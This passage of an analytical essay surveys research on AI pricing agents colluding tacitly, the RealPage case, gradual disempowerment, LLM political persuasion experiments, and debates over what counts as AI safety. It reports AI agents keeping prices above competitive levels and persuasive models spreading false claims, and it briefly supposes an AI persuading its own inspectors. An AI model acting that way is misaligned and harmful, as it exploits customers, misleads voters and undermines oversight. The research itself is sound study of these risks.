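The same market shows why a profit-seeking program would leave a high price alone. Suppose that each unit costs the seller $1 and that there are 100 possible customers. The demand formula in the experiment then gives these results for one round:

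| | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive) | $22 | $22 | 94 |
| Both charge $1.92 (monopoly) | $34 | $34 | 73 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 | 84 |

If both sellers start at $1.92, A can gain $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds with $1.47 in the next round and A has to match it, A earns $22 in that round instead of $34. This single round of punishment leaves A with $63 over the two rounds, less than the $68 it would have made by keeping its price at $1.92.

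Customers who still buy pay 45 cents more, and 21 of the original 94 no longer buy.

### Doubts about the simulation

At typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to learn, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment at random with real customers for even a few months. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, though the skill transferred poorly. When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the collusive gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

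Other economists doubt that the programs collude at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises this dispute. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that apparent collusion can arise because the programs explored too little. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on the program's design, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits that other prices would have brought.

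Assad and colleagues studied pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. That pattern fits collusion better than it fits software that merely predicts demand well. The stations did not disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers had to infer it from price movements.

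### Language models as price setters

A language model needs no such training period, because its developer has already trained it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. They told each copy in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. Each copy saw prices from the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for itself, but it could not contact the other seller.

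The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first wording, profits came close to the monopoly level, while with the second, the average price was only about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition.

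The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a warning against price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The effect is small, but it shows that the notes influenced prices.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. The average profit was 27.19, against 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly:

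*(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43*

The newer model therefore captured 43% of the possible gain. This was clearly less than GPT-4 captured with the same wording, so collusion does not simply grow with capability, but two years of development had not removed it.

Real competitors may use models from different companies, which could make silent coordination harder. Lee tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from four developers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the possible gain, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than one would expect from its partners' results, and only a market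 with all four models was clearly less collusive than average. Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below Gemini when they shared a market with it, and so earned more. A regulator who went after the firm that raised its price first might therefore miss the firms that profited most.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that differences between the agents weaken collusion. It also tested an explicit instruction not to collude, and prices fell to about $1.04 for a product that cost $1 to supply, far below the normal competitive price of $1.47. Such a low price would please customers for a while but might put small sellers out of business. *Institutional AI* also tested a ban, in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Lee reports that the ban made no difference by itself, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rules reduced collusion.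 Telling agents not to collude is therefore not yet a reliable safeguard, especially since each seller would have to add the instruction against its own interest.

### RealPage and the missing agreement

The best-known legal case about pricing software involved a different mechanism, an alleged agreement among landlords to share their data and let software align their rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells the software, which recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 ProPublica reported that it drew on private data about rents in competing buildings. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department added six large landlords to the case in January 2025.

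RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that the software also lowered rents to fill empty flats. Research by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim partly supports both sides. Buildings with such software raised rents more than others in a boom and cut them more in a downturn, as a well-informed landlord would. But the researchers also found higher rents where more landlords used the software. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through the software cost affected tenants about $70 a month on average.

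In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. It could train its models on such data only once the data was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also accept a monitor and change features that kept rents from falling, but it would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. In a separate class action brought by tenants, 26 property companies agreed to pay more than $141 million.

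These terms would not have affected the experiments, where the programs used only prices that every competitor could see. The main US law against collusion, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, which did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. If two shopkeepers independently buy pricing programs and the programs settle on high prices, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

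Sellers may not know that their pricing algorithms are colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. They point out that several sellers could act in good faith on this reassurance and still overcharge their customers. Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who cannot rerun a human manager's decisions but could demand a firm's software and test it in a simulated market. Such a test could reveal whether the software punishes rivals for cutting prices, though legislators would still have to decide whether to forbid this.

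### Training systems to obey the law

One proposed remedy is legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that law has a legitimacy that company policies lack, because in a democracy it comes from public, accountable institutions. They propose that an AI system could obey the rules that would bind a person in its place, use methods of legal interpretation in unclear cases, or use legal concepts as a model for building trust and cooperation.

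The proposal to make AI systems obey the law as people must would prevent some collusion. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in 2026 that models colluded when they could communicate with each other. A person who fixes prices in messages to a competitor commits a crime, so a law-abiding system would refuse to do the same. It should also refuse to pool confidential rent data.

Holding AI systems to the laws that bind human managers would not stop tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. A manager who watches a rival's prices and decides not to start a price war breaks no US law, and an AI system bound by those laws could do the same.

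A system that interprets the law might reason that competition law exists to protect customers, and so keep its prices low even if sellers had not agreed to fix them. But it would give up profits that courts allow human sellers to keep, and few owners would choose it over a competing system. Kolt and colleagues also doubt that current systems can do this kind of reasoning well. Legal concepts could even work against customers, since the law of agency, for instance, requires an agent to be loyal to whoever it acts for, in this case the seller.

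Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" and not as a substitute for regulation. The law would have to change before legal alignment could address silent collusion. Legislators could ban pricing strategies that punish price cuts, which would give a legally aligned system a rule to follow. The ban would be hard to word, because a shop that matches a competitor's lower price may be punishing the price cut or simply competing.

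### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Collusion between programs is an example of Großmann's general claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned systems do not necessarily form an aligned group. He argues this partly on purely logical grounds. If a group of aligned systems needs a separate check, then the assurance about each member did not carry over to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with customers, institutions and changing incentives, so people have to establish alignment again at every level.

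The pricing programs illustrate the last step. Together they serve both owners almost as well as a monopoly would. An inspector who checked only whether the programs did what their owners wanted would find nothing wrong, because the harm falls on people other than the owners.

Großmann relies on experiments for his account of group behaviour. Besides the studies of business ethics and shifting opinions in the opening section, he cites Nakamura and colleagues, who gave several agents a shared cooperative goal. Private communication could lead the agents to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group, although they did not always collude after discussing it. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interact can change the group's decision, even with identical models and instructions.

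The pricing simulation comes closer to starting with perfectly aligned agents than these experiments do. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, a program could have improved its own result by only about 0.2% on average by changing its strategy, given what its competitor was doing. Each program did its assigned job almost perfectly, but the outcome was still bad for customers.

That job, however, was to serve one owner. Programs aligned with society as a whole, including the customers, would presumably have charged less. The simulation is therefore good evidence that serving each owner is not the same as serving society, but it doesn't show whether systems aligned with society would fail in the same way. Großmann supports that stronger conclusion mainly by arguing that people disagree about what society wants, and that a system judging consequences would have to predict how everyone else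 will react.

### From one market to a whole society

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has four main steps:

- Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas.
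- AI can do more and more of this, and competition rewards those who let it.
- As institutions need people less, people have less power to make those institutions serve them.
- A loss of influence in one area makes losses elsewhere harder to repair, so the decline could become permanent.

Taxation shows how being needed gives people power. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a third of workers go on strike. The government loses about 23% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and taxes on wages brought in only 10% of revenue, the same strike would cost the government about 3%.

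The closest real evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Michael Ross and other political scientists have found that oil-rich states tend to have less democratic governments, as one would expect if rulers who do not need taxpayers can ignore them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. So the need for taxpayers is at most one of several things that support democracy.

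Firms are handing some decisions to AI, though economists still dispute whether it is replacing workers. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs that are AI-related has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and report that several airlines have adopted generative AI for pricing.

Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on reasoning for the claim that people would lose power. People's preference for flattering chatbots offers a little cultural evidence, since a market that follows such preferences can drift away from what is good for its customers even while they are free to choose. There is also familiar evidence that losses reinforce each other, because wealth buys political influence, which protects wealth. But governments have also broken up monopolies and taxed fortunes, so the process can run in the other direction. The claim that the loss would be permanent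 is the most speculative, because nobody has observed a permanent loss.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One objection is that if everyone had a capable AI adviser loyal to their interests, people would learn early that they were losing influence and could organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that advice does not remove competitive pressure. A manager may understand that replacing staff weakens everyone's position in the long run, and still do it because a competitor will otherwise offer lower prices.

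The pricing experiments support that reply, since the programs served their owners' interests and still harmed everyone else. But customers could use programs too, and a shopping assistant that checked every seller would make price cuts more rewarding and collusion harder to maintain. It might also create a new weakness. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on how platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit the biases of such assistants, so that consumers lose even though nobody has agreed to collude.

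Critics also point out that people can have power without being needed for their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and receive public money. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that no society has tested these protections when hardly anyone's work mattered. Both points are true, but they do not show that the protections would fail. Citizens could own shares in AI companies through a public fund, much as Norwegians own their oil wealth, and so keep an income and a vote on how the companies behave.

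Such a fund would be much easier to create while governments still depend on workers' taxes. This is a reason to start research before the use of AI becomes hard to reverse, even if the final outcome is unlikely.

People who regard AI as a normal technology would say that slow adoption leaves decades for corrections. Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change, but they worry about it because each step can benefit whoever takes it, so nobody has a strong reason to stop. Slow change can at least be measured, and they call for ways to track how much influence people still have. Economists could follow workers' share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. If both held steady for many years while AI took over a large part of the work, that would be important evidence against the argument.

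## Political persuasion and the boundary of AI safety research

People who lost their economic influence would still have votes, but those votes would protect them less if someone with a good language model could cheaply change what they want. Researchers have started to measure how well AI can change political opinions. This work needs people who can train models as well as people who understand voters, so it is also a good test case for who should study AI's social effects.

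Institutions disagree about how to classify this risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks most closely. Three months later, the European Union's AI code of practice listed harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. For example, if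 the control group averaged 50 and the participants who talked with a model averaged 59, the effect would be nine percentage points.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points from a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Giving the model information about the person, such as age, party and existing opinions, added less than half a point on average, although public concern often focuses on such targeting.

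Instructions had a greater effect. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

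The team also tried training for persuasion directly. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about six points to about nine, which matched the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore can't stop a small group with some technical skill from obtaining persuasive AI.

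The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The team used another model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, so lying did not seem to be what changed people's minds. The falsehoods were more likely a by-product of making as many claims as possible. As with ChatGPT's flattery, rewarding a model for its effect on people did not make it more truthful.

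### Debaters, canvassers and a later follow-up

Those experiments did not show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

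| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

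AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The gap in length and speed might be smaller in a real campaign, because the study's rules prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

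Participants were poor judges of accuracy, as the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up. People who feel well informed after such a conversation may feel that way only because they heard many claims.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with an AI system or with one of eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. A pound is a small amount, but the participants were giving up real money, which is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale.

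In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 could be chance. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation with an AI system can therefore have a small effect that lasts for most of a year.

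### An argument against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used the same ability to correct false beliefs. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

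So persuasion need not reduce accuracy, at least when the facts favour the persuader. It is less clear why this effect lasted while the political effects mostly faded. Perhaps it lasted because the model refuted specific evidence, and people do not easily forget that evidence was wrong. Opinions about tax policy depend more on values, and the next news report can change them back.

Few people have a friend with the patience and knowledge to discuss the moon landings point by point, but a chatbot could do this for millions. However, Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The benefit depends on who instructs the model, and testing only how persuasive it is cannot show whether it will be used to correct conspiracy beliefs or spread them.

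### From a survey to an election

In an experiment closer to a real vote, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is well below the effects on policy issues, perhaps because voters had firmer opinions about the candidates. The 3.9 points are a change in support, not the percentage of people who changed their vote, and somebody whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 would still vote for Trump.

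The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have such conversations:

*average shift = share of voters reached × effect per conversation*

If a campaign gets 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot and the effect is 12.9 points, average opinion among all voters moves by about 0.65 points at first. If the effect fades to 1.9 points by the election, the average shift is about 0.1 points. A shift of that size could matter only in a very close race, and the opposing campaign can use a chatbot too.

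Even 5% may be too high. Survey participants were paid, while most voters would probably close the chat window or never open it. Those who kept talking might already support the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier findings that changes in attitude can be unrelated to changes in behaviour, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at prompting real political action.

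Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot every week, some of them about politics. If a developer gave such a chatbot a slight preference for one side, the developer would not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation, and the chatbot could repeat its arguments for months. The experiments did not measure repeated conversations or their effect on votes, so nobody knows whether the effects would add up.

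There is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can persuade people, but only weak evidence that this affects elections. The research still supports the claim that a system can meet its specification and harm society. A model that changes voters' opinions with many partly false claims does what its user asked, but the voters it talks to would object. The research also supports studying these effects early, because a country cannot rerun an election if researchers later find that a chatbot influenced it.

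### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests its models for severe risks before release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model would reach the highest level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, according to the text quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

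The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the tracked categories because it did not fit these criteria.

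This reasoning has some merit. People can answer an argument or change their minds again, whereas nobody can recall a virus. In Hackenburg's follow-up, most of the effect wore off. But a fading opinion can still have lasting results if it is strongest on the day of a vote. The criteria leave out damage to a democracy largely because they measure harm in deaths or dollars, and such damage is hard to express in either.

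When OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would still address persuasion, using its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely on its terms of service and monitor how people used the models after release.

These measures suit persuasion because whether it does harm depends on how people use it. But an investigation begins only once people are using a model, whereas a test beforehand can delay its release. The blogger thezvi agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. The company could have kept measuring persuasion before each release without treating it like a biological weapon.

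OpenAI continued to use the framework itself. In its August 2026 post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company applied it to a forthcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### Manipulation in the European code

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do.

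OpenAI signed the code and so committed to assessing in Europe a risk it had just removed from its own list. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a safety risk, not how persuasive the models are. The EU includes harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights in its definition, whereas OpenAI's definition requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage. More experiments would not settle which definition is better.

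### Two ways to draw the boundary

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They call this the Safety Conception. By this standard, research on biased risk scores, surveillance or lost jobs belongs to the field as much as research on AI that escapes human control.

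They think many researchers would accept this definition but don't follow it in practice. Philosophers distinguish a manifest concept, the one people believe they are using, from an operative concept, the one that guides their decisions. For example, a researcher whose manifest concept of AI safety is preventing harm might still leave a study of welfare algorithms out of a safety conference, which would show that their operative concept is different.

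Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than what the words really mean. This approach is known as conceptual engineering. Their answer matters because the boundaries of a field influence who gets grants, whose papers people read and which experts governments consult. They want people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes to work together more, and both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

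The definition depends on a project's aim, so it can classify the same work in different ways. Training a model to predict which replies change minds is safety research if the purpose is to understand and limit a danger, but marketing research if the purpose is to sell insurance, even though both projects could produce the same model. Even research that meets the definition can add to the harm. Hackenburg's team withheld most of its transcripts partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive systems.

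In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a literature survey to argue that the field should be broad. They searched two scholarly databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. Most of these papers deal with practical problems in existing kinds of systems. The most common problem was noise and outliers, meaning data with errors or unusual cases. Others included deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, and machines that try dangerous actions while learning.

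The review is good evidence that AI safety has never been only about human extinction, but weaker evidence that the field already studies social effects. A paper on making a classifier more reliable with blurred photographs, for example, may mention society only in the introduction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers tied to one area of application, which probably removed many studies of a particular court or benefits office. They largely left out online forums and papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place.

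Other researchers define the field more narrowly for practical reasons. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Their list covers technical work and leaves out policy research, although the steering committee included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, whose 2015 agenda began with economics and law. Rival companies and governments can probably agree more easily on how to test a model than on how to regulate one.

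Their list still covers several social effects. They call for ways to measure whether chatbots reinforce harmful beliefs, and for cautious trials of effects on mental health, like those for new medicines. They also list society's ability to withstand misuse and failures under a separate heading, because prevention efforts had shown gaps. So a technical field can study how its systems affect people and still leave the resulting laws to others.

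### Would a wider field neglect catastrophe?

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has good reason to resist the broad definition. If political advertising, job losses and bias all count as AI safety, a foundation could spend its whole safety budget without funding any work on keeping powerful systems under control.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think funders should judge each project on its merits. Suppose one project has a one in a thousand chance of preventing ten million deaths, and another will certainly prevent 500. The first would save 10,000 lives in expectation and the second 500, so a funder who compares them fairly chooses the first, whatever the field is called.

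A committee that prefers reliable evidence may keep choosing the smaller project, because somebody can probably check the 500 but nobody can measure the chance of one in a thousand. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't dismiss this worry by saying that a label changes nothing, because they argue that boundaries affect money and influence. A funder could address the worry by keeping separate budgets for catastrophic and present harms within one field.

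Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI system with its own goals might use persuasion on the people who are supposed to inspect it. An experiment on how easily people accept false claims from a model is therefore relevant to loss of control as well as to elections. Excluding persuasion from safety research because it is a "social" problem would also weaken research on catastrophic risks.

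Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry about the reverse, that too much emphasis on extinction drives away researchers who doubt such predictions and makes them resist useful safety measures. This is plausible, but their evidence is a review of papers, which can't show why people stayed out of the field. Both sides are guessing how researchers and funders would respond to a different label.

### Who is competent to study society?

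Safety researchers trained in computer science may know little about surveys, voters or labour markets. They could easily assume that whatever changes people's survey answers will also change how they vote, or repeat mistakes that political scientists corrected decades ago.

The persuasion experiments suggest a solution, which is for machine learning researchers and social scientists to work together. Hackenburg's teams included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from universities including Oxford and the London School of Economics. They needed skill in machine learning to build a system that picks the most persuasive reply, and skill in social science to choose a suitable control group and check whether the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. Either group would have found it harder to produce such good evidence alone.

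But joint teams still leave some questions to political scientists, such as how many voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot. The answer could change the estimated effect more than any improvement in the model. Lack of expertise is therefore a strong reason for safety researchers not to work alone, though only a weak objection to their doing part of the work.

### Beneficial for whom?

If a chatbot persuades 10,000 people to support higher taxes, some people will think it helped society and others will think it did harm. If people don't agree on what "beneficial" means, researchers who promise to keep AI beneficial may end up promoting their own politics.

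AI safety research could aim only at preventing harm, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. People who disagree about taxes can agree that a chatbot should not invent tax figures. But they will still disagree about some harms, and no generally accepted classification of AI's social effects exists to settle those disagreements.

Defining safety research only as preventing harm also excludes some beneficial work. Costello's experiment used AI to reduce false beliefs that people already held. Because it was not aimed at preventing harm from AI, it would not count as safety research under the Safety Conception, although it is an excellent example of a benefit worth keeping. The goal of keeping AI's effect on society beneficial is therefore broader than even this broad definition of the field.

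Researchers can contribute a great deal without deciding what is good for everyone. They can measure how much a model changes people's opinions, how many of its claims are true and whether it argues equally well for both sides. Legislators can then decide what to permit, much as they would have to choose between the fairness standards for risk scores. If developers make that choice alone, they gain political influence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could tilt public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

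### Safety as publicity

Companies have an interest in calling work they would do anyway "safety" because the word makes them look good. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many of the safety tests they examined rose with models' general ability. A developer can then present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work. A wider definition of safety would let companies apply the label to even more of their ordinary work, since almost any useful product prevents some harm.

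A narrow definition of AI safety can help a company's publicity. The company could advertise that it passed every test in its own safety framework, and the public might not notice that the framework omits persuasion. Outsiders need enough detail to check what the company tested and what it found. How much detail developers publish is therefore a better guide to their work on social effects than whether they call that work safety.

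### What developers disclose

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly independent studies and public rankings. They looked for seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
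- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. On bias, for example, a report scored 0 if it did not mention the topic, 1 if it said only that the model might be biased, and 2 if it gave a result on a named test. It scored 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer had carried out the test and what the result meant. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers adapted the scale to credit details such as the hardware used.

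Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because a developer's report scored zero on every topic it omitted, whereas the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was bound to contain something about bias. The low average for developers is more informative than the comparison, because it means that a typical report did not mention every topic even vaguely.

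Some companies published much more than others. In a sample of developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. Only about 8% of the developers' reports contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but they can't find out what a developer paid its contractors or how much electricity a training run used unless somebody tells them.

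Reporting on environmental costs fell from an average of 2 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Developers clearly know how to report these costs, since several once did. Trends on other topics are less steady. Reporting on bias also fell over the years, but it recovered in the last quarter that Reuel and colleagues examined, which included only 11 models.

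Ten interviews with developers help explain the gaps. One person called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they do not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned a lack of staff and good tests. Ten people cannot represent the whole industry, but their explanations fit the fact that developers report most on offensive content, the topic most likely to embarrass a company's customers.

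Reuel and colleagues recommend standard reporting templates, support for independent evaluators and legal protection for developers who disclose problems in good faith. They also warn that pressure to publish could produce superficial compliance. They score detail without judging the quality of a test, so a company could get a 3 for describing a poor test thoroughly.

The audit also leaves out effects on society as a whole, such as changes in trust, inequality or the concentration of power. Reuel and colleagues excluded these because they depend on how people use a model after its release, which a developer may not know in advance. Their seven topics concern a model's properties and how its developer made it, and correspond roughly to the lowest of Weidinger and colleagues' three levels of evaluation. A developer could therefore score 3 on every topic without publishing anything about elections,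 entry-level jobs or rents.
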